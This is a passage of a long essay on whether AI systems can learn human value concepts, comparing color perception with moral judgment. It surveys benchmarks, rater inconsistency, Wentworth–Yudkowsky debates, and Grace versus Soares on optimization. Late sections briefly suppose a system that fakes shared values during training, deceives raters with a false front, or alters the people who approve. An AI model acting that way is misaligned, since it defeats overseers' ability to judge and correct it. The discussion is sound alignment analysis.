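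Bedny's laboratory later studied how blind people fill the gaps in what they have heard. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. On average, a sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of the same group. Blind participants often reasoned from what the maker was trying to do. One said that fairy tale books are "usually geared toward children, and colors grab a kid's attention", while a sighted participant mentioned the colorful books at home.

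A version of GPT-4 trained only on text did fairly well on the same questions, and its answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of each human group. Some of its mistakes were strange. For example, it gave scrapbooking tape far more colors than it gave the average object, while sighted people gave the tape slightly fewer than their average. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had learned anything like the theory of makers and purposes that blind people seem to use, or had simply remembered far more text.

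### Would an AI have our concepts?

AI alignment researchers have had their own version of this debate. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (johnswentworth, 2024) traces the main disagreement between John Wentworth and Yudkowsky, who both worry about advanced AI, largely to "natural abstraction". This is the hypothesis that very different learners would arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If it failed badly enough, nobody could reliably translate human concepts into the terms in which an AI system represents the world.

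Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* with a less extreme position than that. He would not be surprised to find something recognizable as the concept of an electron inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the learner's own workings as well as on the environment. His example was the concept "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might lack it and instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky called human values "heavily reflective", and thought that most people overlook this because they project the boundaries of their concepts onto the world.

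A reflective concept in this sense is very close to a response-dependent concept whose subjects include the person using it. But red seems to be reflective too, since its boundary depends on human eyes, and machines without eyes like ours have learned to apply it to typical cases. So being reflective can't be enough to stop a machine from learning a concept. The difficulty must also depend on how complicated the mechanism behind the human response is, and the three kinds of cone in the eye are far simpler than whatever makes a person judge that a joke went too far. It must also depend on how much evidence of that mechanism people leave behind.

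One commenter asked whether any two people would have the same problem with each other, since no two brains are identical. Others thought this was a matter of degree, and that humans, who share a basic design, differ much less from one another than from an AI.

Another commenter accepted that values depend on how people work inside but drew the opposite conclusion, because predictions about people depend on the same inner workings. People behave enough like agents pursuing goals that representing those goals is an efficient way to predict them. An AI that became good at predicting people would therefore probably represent their values somewhere, whatever its own goals were. The commenter suggested, less confidently, that it would also represent what people would come to value after more thought, as someone watching a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will care about later.

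One objection is that what people pursue is often very different from the values they profess. One reply is that professed values also help to predict people, because people use them to understand themselves. A person's failed attempt to explain what they would ideally want is easier to predict if you know what they are getting at, just as students' mistakes in a math problem are easier to predict if you know the correct answer.

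Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half after the original exchange. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally the way people do, but doubted that this mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. He suggested that any good predictor of people might still form the human concept, though he wasn't confident of this. Even then, an AI would use the concept to model people, much as a blind person can use "yellow" without ever picking out a banana by its color. Wentworth thought developers might be able to use such concepts in alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about them merely because it had them.

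Another exchange in the same discussion shows a weak point in the argument from prediction. One participant imagined an AI that simulates the whole world at the level of quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by predicting the results of each sound its loudspeaker might make, without ever using a concept such as "company" or "agree". Someone else asked what difference that would make if the AI always acted as though it understood. The reply was that its substitute for "agree" might fit familiar cases and then go badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. But an AI that could predict people perfectly could also predict how they would answer "Does this count as agreeing?" and use those answers to correct its substitute.

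A real system has too little computing power to simulate every particle, so we have reason to expect it to use shorter descriptions of people, but these need not be the ones people use. One commenter argued that finding the concepts behind human behavior takes interpretation as well as facts, and compared people to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at a certain temperature, or that it wants only its own sensor to be at that temperature, and nothing in the device settles which is right. Unlike a thermostat, though, a person can object to being misread. Someone who is told that they care only about *feeling* loved can reply that they would hate to be deceived.

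### Predicting verdicts and judging acts

For color, having a good model of human responses is close to having the concept. A machine that could work out how any surface would look in daylight to people with normal color vision could apply "red" to new things, explain why a badly lit photograph fooled someone, and correct someone's mistake. The blind participants could already reason about the colors of objects that nobody had ever seen. They lacked a way to tell an object's color for themselves, and a talking color detector, which reads out the color of a shirt, makes up for much of that.

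A model of people's judgments can diverge from the concept more for cruelty than for color. As late as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. A model that predicted those doctors' judgments would have classified the practice as not cruel. A better model might have exposed the mistake by predicting what the doctors would say if they knew how much the babies felt. On David Lewis's theory, a model that could predict people's answers to every question under his ideal conditions would capture everything about value.

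On McDowell's theory, we could still ask whether those better-informed responses were merited. To have the concept of cruelty, the machine would need to treat a baby's pain as a reason against the operation, and not only as a fact that changes what doctors say. The shapelessness argument doesn't rule this out for a learner that can follow people's reasons as well as their verdicts. The study of blind adults is some evidence that conversation conveys reasons well. But the participants, though they couldn't see color, had needs and purposes like everyone else's, and could use them to work out why someone would want a children's book to be colorful. A machine might have to learn about those needs and purposes from testimony too.

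## How well do machines learn human value judgments?

On short moral cases with a yes-or-no answer, leading language models give the same verdict as most people nearly nine times in ten. They do worse when people disagree, when the people live outside the West, and when researchers compare reasons as well as verdicts. Some of these failures come from the human answers, which are less consistent than color matches. One rater, for example, scored the same polite greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

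### Learning from 25 actions

A robot that is scolded for stealing candy should infer that stealing money is wrong too, without having to try it. To do that, it has to treat the two thefts as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023, presented at NeurIPS 2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether a machine learns values faster and more safely if it judges similarity as people do.

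The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Twenty people rated the morality of the actions from 0 to 100, and other groups rated nine more qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. Another 200 people judged how similar each pair of actions was. The researchers also obtained similarity scores for these pairs from 20 language models.

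A simple learning program then used one model's similarity scores at a time to estimate the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the average human rating for its choice. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions in these rounds. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 without learning anything more.

The closer a model's similarity scores were to people's, the better the program chose among the new actions. For morality the correlation was 0.63, and it rose to 0.77 when the researchers compared only the similarities between old and new actions. As a check, they gave the program similarity scores based on the length of the descriptions. It then chose actions that people had rated below 50 about 438 times in 1,000, compared with 18 times when it used people's similarity judgments.

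Human-like similarity scores did not help the program predict how *difficult* people would find a new action. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so the ratings don't reflect a shared standard.

The test was too easy for chat models that played the same game directly. They almost never chose an immoral action, and the correlation between human-like similarity and reward fell to 0.1. The study therefore shows that human-like similarity helps a simple learner that gets little feedback, but it provides much less evidence about what separates one modern chat model from another.

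Later researchers looked for moral concepts inside the networks. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that used a simple linear method to read categories of moral concern from a model's internal activity. This suggests that models pick up these categories from text without moral labels. The paper also lists signs that what models learn is fragile: models' verdicts on particular cases can conflict with principles they endorse, and their justifications can change with the apparent identity of the person asking.

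### The value behind a choice

Suppose you have always chosen doctors who take time to explain your treatment, and by coincidence they have all been family doctors. An assistant that watched you could conclude either that you value explanations or that you like family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this ambiguity in *Deep Value Benchmark*.

A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices made by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that treats people justly and writes informally. The model then predicts a choice in which the styles are swapped, so that the agent that avoids harm now writes informally. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value instead of the style.

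The nine models averaged 0.30, and every one scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the style.

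A low score shows what a model assumes when the examples leave the question open, so it is not exactly a mistake about the evidence. For example, if a child picks red squares over green circles forty times, nobody can tell from those choices whether the child likes red or likes squares. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the value is the better assumption because values are what people want to want, which is also how David Lewis defined valuing.

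Participants predicted the expected choice 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user cared about, so it is unclear how well people would do without being told. The models also did well at identifying which option matched a given value, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring the value from choices. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

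A value and a style are rarely perfectly correlated in real preference data. But if raters tend to like answers that are both honest and polite, a reward model can get most of its accuracy by learning to reward politeness. Developers can reduce this risk by including rude honest answers and polite dishonest ones in the training data.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of human and machine moral verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 cases selected from the dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues built in 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of the cases. Pairs of human judges agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, which means that all three agreed on about 82 percent of cases and split two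 to one on the rest.

The judges and models also gave reasons. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car." All the judges and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three judges called the theft irrelevant to the toll, while every model called the excuse morally wrong. Across excuses of this kind, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent of the time), and the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 percent). People also cited broken promises more often than the models did.

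Some of this difference reflects disagreement among people. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' chosen principles by dividing the number both chose by the number either chose. For excuses, the overlap was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model, so the models matched a person's choices almost as well as another person did. But the overlap among the leading models was 0.48, which suggests that they share patterns of explanation that people don't. All five human judges were Central European, and a different group might have given different reasons.

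Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar pattern with a single story. A physician discovers fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the physician's moral character across these versions much as people did. However, every model rated a physician who reported the fraud as more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and people did not. People also saw more hostility in the physician who reported it, but the models mostly did not.

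If responses alone determine value, these differences matter only when they lead to different verdicts in new cases. They matter more on John McDowell's view that values merit responses, because a machine then has to learn what counts as a reason. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of that, since the reasons people and models give are not always what led to their verdicts.

### Whose values do the models learn?

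*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable people in each of 55 countries consider 19 kinds of behavior, and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. The best model's correlation with the survey was 0.90. The models' average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but only 0.61 for the rest of the world.

Even the good scores may be partly due to memorization. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, warn that models have very likely seen the survey's questions and results in training. They used the European Social Survey instead and compared the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries with those of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models' answers were closer to those of richer people, better-educated people and people in more Western parts of Europe. *Made-in China, Thinking in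 America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, so where a developer is based may matter less than one would expect.

Wightman and colleagues asked the models for their own answers, which may differ from the information they have about other people. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The table shows the average distance between GPT-5.4's answers and those of the people surveyed, where 0 is a perfect match.

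| What the researchers did | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Asked in the local language, without naming a country | 0.34 |
| Said that the user came from the country | 0.34 |
| Asked the model to answer as a person from the country | 0.31 |
| Asked it to predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.27 |

Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models. No model could reach a distance of 0, because each gave one answer to each question while people's answers varied. Predictions improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and much less on democracy and trust in institutions.

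Asking in the local language moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion than asking in English did. By contrast, GPT-4 shifted its color boundaries toward those of Russian speakers when researchers asked in Russian. Anyone who uses a language well has to learn its color words, but a person can speak perfect Arabic without sharing the values of most Egyptians.

Larger language models have moral preferences closer to the human average, but the improvement with size is slow. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. People in 233 countries and territories had made 40 million of these choices. The distance between a model's preferences and the human average fell by about 21 percent for each tenfold increase in the model's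 size. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models also exaggerate human preferences, choosing the same side almost every time where people are divided.

### How steady are the human answers?

The next table compares agreement on color with agreement on moral questions and harm. The studies used different measures, so only large differences are informative.

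| Judgment | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a color difference | Other people's ratings | Average mismatch of about 28 percent |
| Size of a color difference | The same person's earlier ratings | Average mismatch of about 17 percent |
| Names for 330 colors | People in an earlier study | 0.74 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Verdicts on 500 moral cases | Other judges | 0.76 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
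| Principles behind those verdicts | Other judges | Overlap of 0.42 for everyday wrongs, 0.27 for excuses |
| Harmfulness of a request, from 0 to 100 | The same person's rating of a reworded request | 71 percent within 15 points, 17 percent more than 30 points apart |

People agree about clear moral cases roughly as well as they agree about color names. This comparison favors the moral cases, because they were short and had only two possible answers, while the people naming colors chose from 15 words. Naming is also one of the areas of color where people vary most. None of the moral results in the table show agreement close to that in color matching, where W. D. Wright found only slight differences between observers.

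*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied harmfulness ratings in two datasets of the kind that developers use to train AI systems. In one, a rater gave a score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to much the same request in different words. In the other, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases.

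### Answers formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these ratings express no settled view. Political scientists have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions had little connection with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher.

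To see which of these was happening, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A person could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

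The researchers looked only at ratings that had already changed, so these counts don't show that most ratings are empty. They also sorted the cases partly by content, assuming that nobody has a real preference about a greeting.

People's answers can count even when they form them on the spot. Observers in a color laboratory decide whether two lights match only when they look, and their answers count because they are nearly the same the next day. Lewis's theory also allows for values that people discover only when they imagine something fully. The problem with the greeting is that the three scores were so weakly related.

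When raters with no view answer anyway, the effect on a reward model depends on whether their answers lean in one direction. Suppose 40 percent of raters have no view and choose at random between two outputs, while 88 percent of the others prefer output A. The choices of the raters with a view would, on their own, give A a two-point lead in the model's scores. With the random choices included, A gets 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 50, or about 73 percent of the choices, and the model learns a lead of only one point, though it still ranks the outputs correctly.

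Suppose 60 percent of raters have a view about which of two outputs is better, and 60 percent of those raters prefer the shorter one. Raters without a view choose the longer one 70 percent of the time. The shorter output then gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30, or 48 percent of the choices, so the reward model ranks the longer output higher even though most raters with a view prefer the shorter one. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

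Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that inconsistent raters can skew results in one direction. In the harmfulness dataset, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing any large group of raters would also change some close votes.

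A statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability would help developers deal with random errors, but it would not show whether a rater who answered unreliably had a weak preference or none. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence that inattention was not the only cause. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

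An easy first step would be to ask each rater a few questions twice. Color scientists routinely did this, but few preference datasets include repeat answers from the same rater.

### How many numbers does a value need?

Three numbers per light are enough to predict which lights will look the same color to people. The blog post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only if those values can similarly be described by a few numbers. It suggests that evolution controlled human motivation through a small number of simple signals, so a few underlying dimensions might explain most of what people care about.

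The argument relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for a machine that learns by watching an expert, such as a skilled driver. The machine assumes that the expert is trying to maximize a weighted sum of k features, which might include speed and the distance to the next car. It knows the features but not the weights. The following number of demonstrations, m, is enough for it to do nearly as well as the expert:

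m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the machine may fall short of the expert, and δ is the acceptable chance that it does worse than that. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. γ determines how far ahead the consequences of an action matter. A value of 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps, and 0.99 to about 100.

For 10 features and 100 steps, ε(1 − γ) is 0.001, and its square is one millionth. Dividing 2k = 20 by this square gives 20 million, and multiplying by ln(400), or about 6, gives 120 million demonstrations. The other results follow in the same way.

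| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

The number of demonstrations needed grows with k, the number of features, because the machine has to estimate how much of each feature the expert's behavior produces, and small errors in many features can add up to a large one. To keep the total error the same, the error allowed per feature has to shrink in proportion to 1/√k, and halving an error takes four times as many demonstrations.

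The paper concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. But the formula gives a number of samples that is enough whatever the weights turn out to be. It doesn't show that a machine needs that many, and a good learner might manage with far fewer.

The formula also depends on a limit on the weights. The effect of k is large if the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, because a thousand features can then each matter a little and their errors can accumulate. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the errors can't accumulate like this, and the k in front of the logarithm disappears. For 100 steps, about 12 million demonstrations are then enough for 10 features and about 21 million for 1,000. The two numbers differ by a factor of less than 2, compared with 177 under the first limit.

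A larger assumption is that the machine already knows the features and that their effects add. For color, the features are the amounts of light at each wavelength, which an instrument can measure and which combine according to Grassmann's laws. For values, the features would be things like betrayal or a good excuse. Even if ten features were enough, a learner would have to recognize them and find out how an excuse changes the seriousness of a betrayal.

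The post cites some evidence that preferences have few dimensions. In one study that split human preferences into 2,048 components, most of the useful ones were among the first 40. In another, four components reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training on a language model. The post also proposes testing whether predictions of people's choices stop improving much after a certain number of comparisons, which should be around 150 if values have about 10 dimensions.

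A commenter objected that a model may represent "good" with a single direction even if goodness isn't simple. A model probably also has one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network already contains so much information about elephants.

This objection also suggests why machines may need few examples in practice. For a language model trained on millions of arguments about cruelty, a rater's labels only need to indicate which of its existing concepts the rater has in mind. Wynn's program could judge 25 new actions after trying 25 others because the similarity scores already contained most of the information it needed. So the number of labels a machine needs depends less on how complicated values are than on how much of that complexity it has already learned.

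### Which failures come from the learner?

A machine's errors can't be explained by the human answers it learned from if another learner could do better with the same answers. Divided opinion is a good test, because a machine can learn to predict a split just as it can learn to predict a consensus. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, together with 51,776 judgments by other users. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often the model and the people found the behavior acceptable.

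The best individual models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. They came close when nearly everyone agreed, but were off by about 34 points when opinion was almost evenly divided. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's answer will be off by 5 points when people split 95 to 5 and by 50 when they split evenly. But a model can vary its answers. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values that people often mention for each topic, the match improved by 64 percent, which suggests that the narrow range of answers was largely a failure of the models.

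The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models had learned which values people mention most, but they mentioned other values too rarely.

The poorer results outside the West probably have two causes. One is that training text contains less about some societies, so models have fewer human responses to learn from. The other is that GPT-5.4's ordinary answers didn't reflect everything it had learned about other countries. It came closer to the survey when Wedgwood and colleagues asked it for a prediction.

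In the Deep Value Benchmark, the examples supported style and value equally, so the preference for style came from the models. The examples were still flawed because they didn't show which of the two mattered. A few choices in which style and value favored different options would have shown this.

No learner could have predicted the third score for the greeting from the first two. Such errors come from inconsistent responses, and developers can reduce them only by asking better questions, repeating them, or letting people say that they have no opinion. But when raters are consistent and disagree with each other, a machine can learn exactly who will say what. Whether it has then learned everything about the case depends on whether the raters' answers determine what is right or only track it.

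## Does a learned value concept hold up when a system optimizes for it?

A model can match most people's judgments about ordinary moral cases and still be a poor guide for a system that chooses among millions of plans. The system looks for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score high because it is very good or because the model overrates it. A wider search finds more plans of both kinds. Color is an easy test of this problem because a system looking for the reddest possible light soon runs out of redder lights, while nobody knows of a similar limit for value.

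### Faces without noses

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a nearly complete description of what people want could still lead to a worthless future. If the description left out boredom, for example, the future that best fit it might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this shows only what happens when someone leaves out a whole component. It gives little evidence about small errors, which we should expect from a machine that learns from a great deal of data. By the same reasoning, we could call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace shows eight pictures, taken without cherry-picking from a website of computer-generated faces, and recalls only one real failure on the site, a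 face of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but networks learn faces from large amounts of data.

Grace adds that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, the result should be no worse on average than leaving the future to some other human. Grace finds it hard to describe values that are close enough to ours to survive training and yet disastrous. One candidate is a system that infers from how rarely people change things that they want everything to stay the same, and so blocks every improvement. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share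 our values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

One objection is that people are extremely good at recognizing faces and much worse at recognizing good futures. If a picture looks like a face to everyone, little else could show that it isn't a good picture of one. But a plan could look wonderful to everyone who reviewed it and still turn out to be terrible, and a network trained on the reviewers' answers would learn to rate it highly too.

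### The most face-like face

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, replied to Grace: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but thought the most face-like image a system could find would not look much like a human face.

The pictures on the website came from two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real photographs or generated ones. A reader replied to Soares that setting all the random numbers to zero, the generator's most probable input, produces a perfectly normal face.

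Others answered that the most probable face isn't the most face-like one. Someone who wants a really good essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which might be one word repeated. To find the most face-like picture, you would search for the one that the discriminator scores highest. One participant, who had not tried this search, predicted that the result would look at least as strange as the pictures from DeepDream, an early program that exaggerated whatever a network detected in an image.

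Defenders of Grace pointed out that a system can generate pictures without such a search. Many newer image generators combine a score for how well a picture fits a request with a model of what real pictures are like, and the model keeps the results realistic. One of them noted that planning systems can work this way too, and that giving more weight to the score produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

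This method works for faces because people who ask for a face usually want a fairly typical one. It is less useful when the goal is something nobody has done before. A system that kept close to typical plans would reject many bad plans because they are very unusual, but it would reject a plan to end malaria for the same reason.

The human brain may also behave oddly under this kind of search. One participant expected that an image designed to excite a person's face-detecting cells as strongly as possible would look quite eerie, and another suggested that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, may already be a mild example. If so, machines that learn our responses badly are only part of the problem. Our responses are reliable for the things we usually encounter, and outside that range even a perfect copy of them would be no more reliable than they are.

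### The reddest red

Suppose a system can show people any light and gets a higher reward the redder they say it looks. It will soon learn that light from only the long-wavelength end of the spectrum gets the best ratings. The ratings then stop rising, because the eye can't register anything redder. If the system chooses a slightly wrong wavelength, people see a slightly different red, and hardly anyone would mind.

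The toy eye described earlier shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the system searches for the light that maximizes receptor B's share of the eye's total response. Light in band 3 produces a response of 2 in B and 1 in C, so B's share is two-thirds. B's share is half in band 2, a third in band 4, and zero in band 1. Mixing bands averages these shares, so no amount of further search will find a light that beats band 3 alone.

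This limits how red a thing can look, not how many things can be red. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they conflict once both people need the same energy for their projects. A system that optimized for as much red as possible could do great damage even if its concept of red were perfect.

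### A color nobody had seen

M cones, the cones in the human eye that respond most to medium wavelengths, are like receptor B in that any ordinary light that excites them also excites at least one of the other two kinds of cone. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) got past this limit by aiming a laser at individual cells.

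The researchers first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified each one's type. Infrared imaging then tracked the eye's tiny movements while the laser delivered 100,000 small doses of light per second, aimed only at the M cones. Participants bit on a bar to keep still, according to Popular Science's *Five people view a never-before-seen color called ‘olo’*, and the color appeared for seconds at a time in a small patch to one side of where they were looking.

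The researchers named this color olo. To show that it was new, they asked participants to match it with other lights, a method W. D. Wright and J. Guild had used in the 1920s. Every participant had to dilute olo with white before it matched even the purest ordinary blue-green, a nearly single-wavelength light between 501 and 512 nanometers. So olo lies outside the range of colors that ordinary light can produce.

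Five people made 222 matches, including those for other colors produced the same way. Some of them were on the research team, Live Science's *Scientists hijacked the human eye* reports, so they knew what they were supposed to see. The researchers guarded against this by mixing in trials in which they aimed each dose two cones away from its target. In those trials, the colors shifted back toward the laser's own color.

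The researchers estimate that, even in the real trials, only a third of the absorbed light stayed in the intended cells and neighboring cones caught the rest. In the toy eye, if the stray light excited the three receptors in the usual proportions for band 3, B's share would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 2/3), or about 78 percent. That is more than any ordinary light can achieve, but less than the 100 percent that perfect aim would give. That 100 percent is a second ceiling, above the one for ordinary light, and researchers knew where it was before they had come near it.

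People could mostly name olo with the color words they already had. Participants called it "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the purest ordinary light of similar hue. One person quoted in Popular Science found it "very nameable" and said it surpassed a green laser pointer, which had once seemed the greenest possible green.

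Existing color words didn't settle whether olo is a green or something between green and blue, a boundary people already disagree about for ordinary colors. They also didn't settle whether olo is an extreme case of a familiar color or a new color that needs its own name. The basic equation for "green" can't answer this second question, because nothing looks olo under normal viewing conditions, but very little depends on the answer. Given the sensitivities of the cones, a machine could also have predicted roughly what people would report, a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen.

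A system rewarded for high "green" ratings might therefore score higher by altering the viewer's retina than by changing the light. Similarly, a system rewarded for approval can change the people who approve.

### Searching for the best plan

Suppose a system has to make the residents of a nursing home as content as possible, using a model of contentment learned from human ratings. The ratings cover better food, more visits and quieter nights. The system finds a drug that would leave the residents blissful all day and indifferent to whether anyone visits, and the model scores this plan higher than anything in the ratings. That score could be a discovery about contentment or a mistake in the model. A few well-understood curves would answer the equivalent question for color, but nobody has anything like them for contentment.

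A little statistics shows why the system would tend to choose plans of this kind. Suppose that the true values of plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the model's errors are random and follow a bell curve too. For familiar plans the errors have a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and for unfamiliar plans σ is 2. On average, a plan with score *s* then has a true value of

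s / (1 + σ²)

A familiar plan that scores 3 is worth 3/1.25, or 2.4. An unfamiliar plan that scores 5 is worth only 5/5, or 1, but the system prefers it because its score is higher. The table shows the average results as the system searches more plans of each kind.

| Plans of each kind | Best familiar score | Its true value | Best unfamiliar score | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
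| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The best unfamiliar plan has the higher score in every row but is worth half as much. The amount by which its score overstates its true value also grows, from 2.7 to 8.7.

But a wider search still finds better plans, even among the unfamiliar ones. Random errors of this kind waste a lot of value without causing a disaster. A stronger search makes the outcome worse only if the errors are of a more harmful kind, for example if a few plans have enormous errors, or if some plans score well because they hide what is wrong with them. One of Soares's defenders argued that the second possibility is the normal case. Even if perfect raters replaced the learned model, a system could satisfy them by building a false front that looks like success. For hard tasks the false front may be much easier to build than the real thing, so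 anyone who sets a system a hard task has to make deceiving the raters at least as hard as doing the task.

The strength of this objection depends on the theory of value. If good plans are the ones people would approve of with full information, a misleading appearance can't make a plan good, because fully informed people would know what it hides. It can fool only the actual raters. For color, actual raters and fully informed people hardly differ, since a person with normal vision in good light is already in nearly the best position to judge.

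### Extending a concept to a new case

Some AI safety researchers hope to avoid the problem by not teaching machines values. One such proposal, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), aims for a system that truthfully answers factual questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond will still be on its pedestal afterward. People would then apply their own values to the answers. The system would need human concepts, which it could learn from examples, but not human values.

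Miles, writing after conversations with John Wentworth and two other researchers, argues that this doesn't work for very unfamiliar plans. When people meet a situation their concepts don't fit, they revise the concepts, and how they revise them depends partly on what they care about. A set of purely factual questions and answers leaves out those values. So a machine could learn exactly how people use a concept today and still not know how they would extend it.

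"Dead" is a good example. Until the middle of the twentieth century, people whose brains had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing too, so nobody had to say which of the two counted as death. Then ventilators could keep such a patient's heart beating, and earlier usage didn't settle whether the patient was dead. In deciding, doctors and lawmakers considered what depended on the answer, including when to end treatment and when surgeons could take organs for transplant. In the nursing home, people would have to decide in a similar way whether residents on the drug were "content". Someone who thinks contentment matters because it reflects how a life is going will apply the word differently from someone who thinks only the feeling matters.

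The people who named olo faced no such stakes. They were free to extend an existing color word or invent a new one, and a machine that guessed wrong would only have used an odd name.

Miles's argument concerns what a machine can learn from factual questions alone. A machine that also learns from arguments about brain death, or from centuries of court decisions, gets a good deal of evidence about how and why people extend their concepts, and it might predict the next extension fairly well. But the argument does show that a machine restricted to facts still needs values once its plans become strange enough. It also suggests that value concepts are more vulnerable than others, because an error in the machine's values would affect how it extends the concepts people use to correct it.

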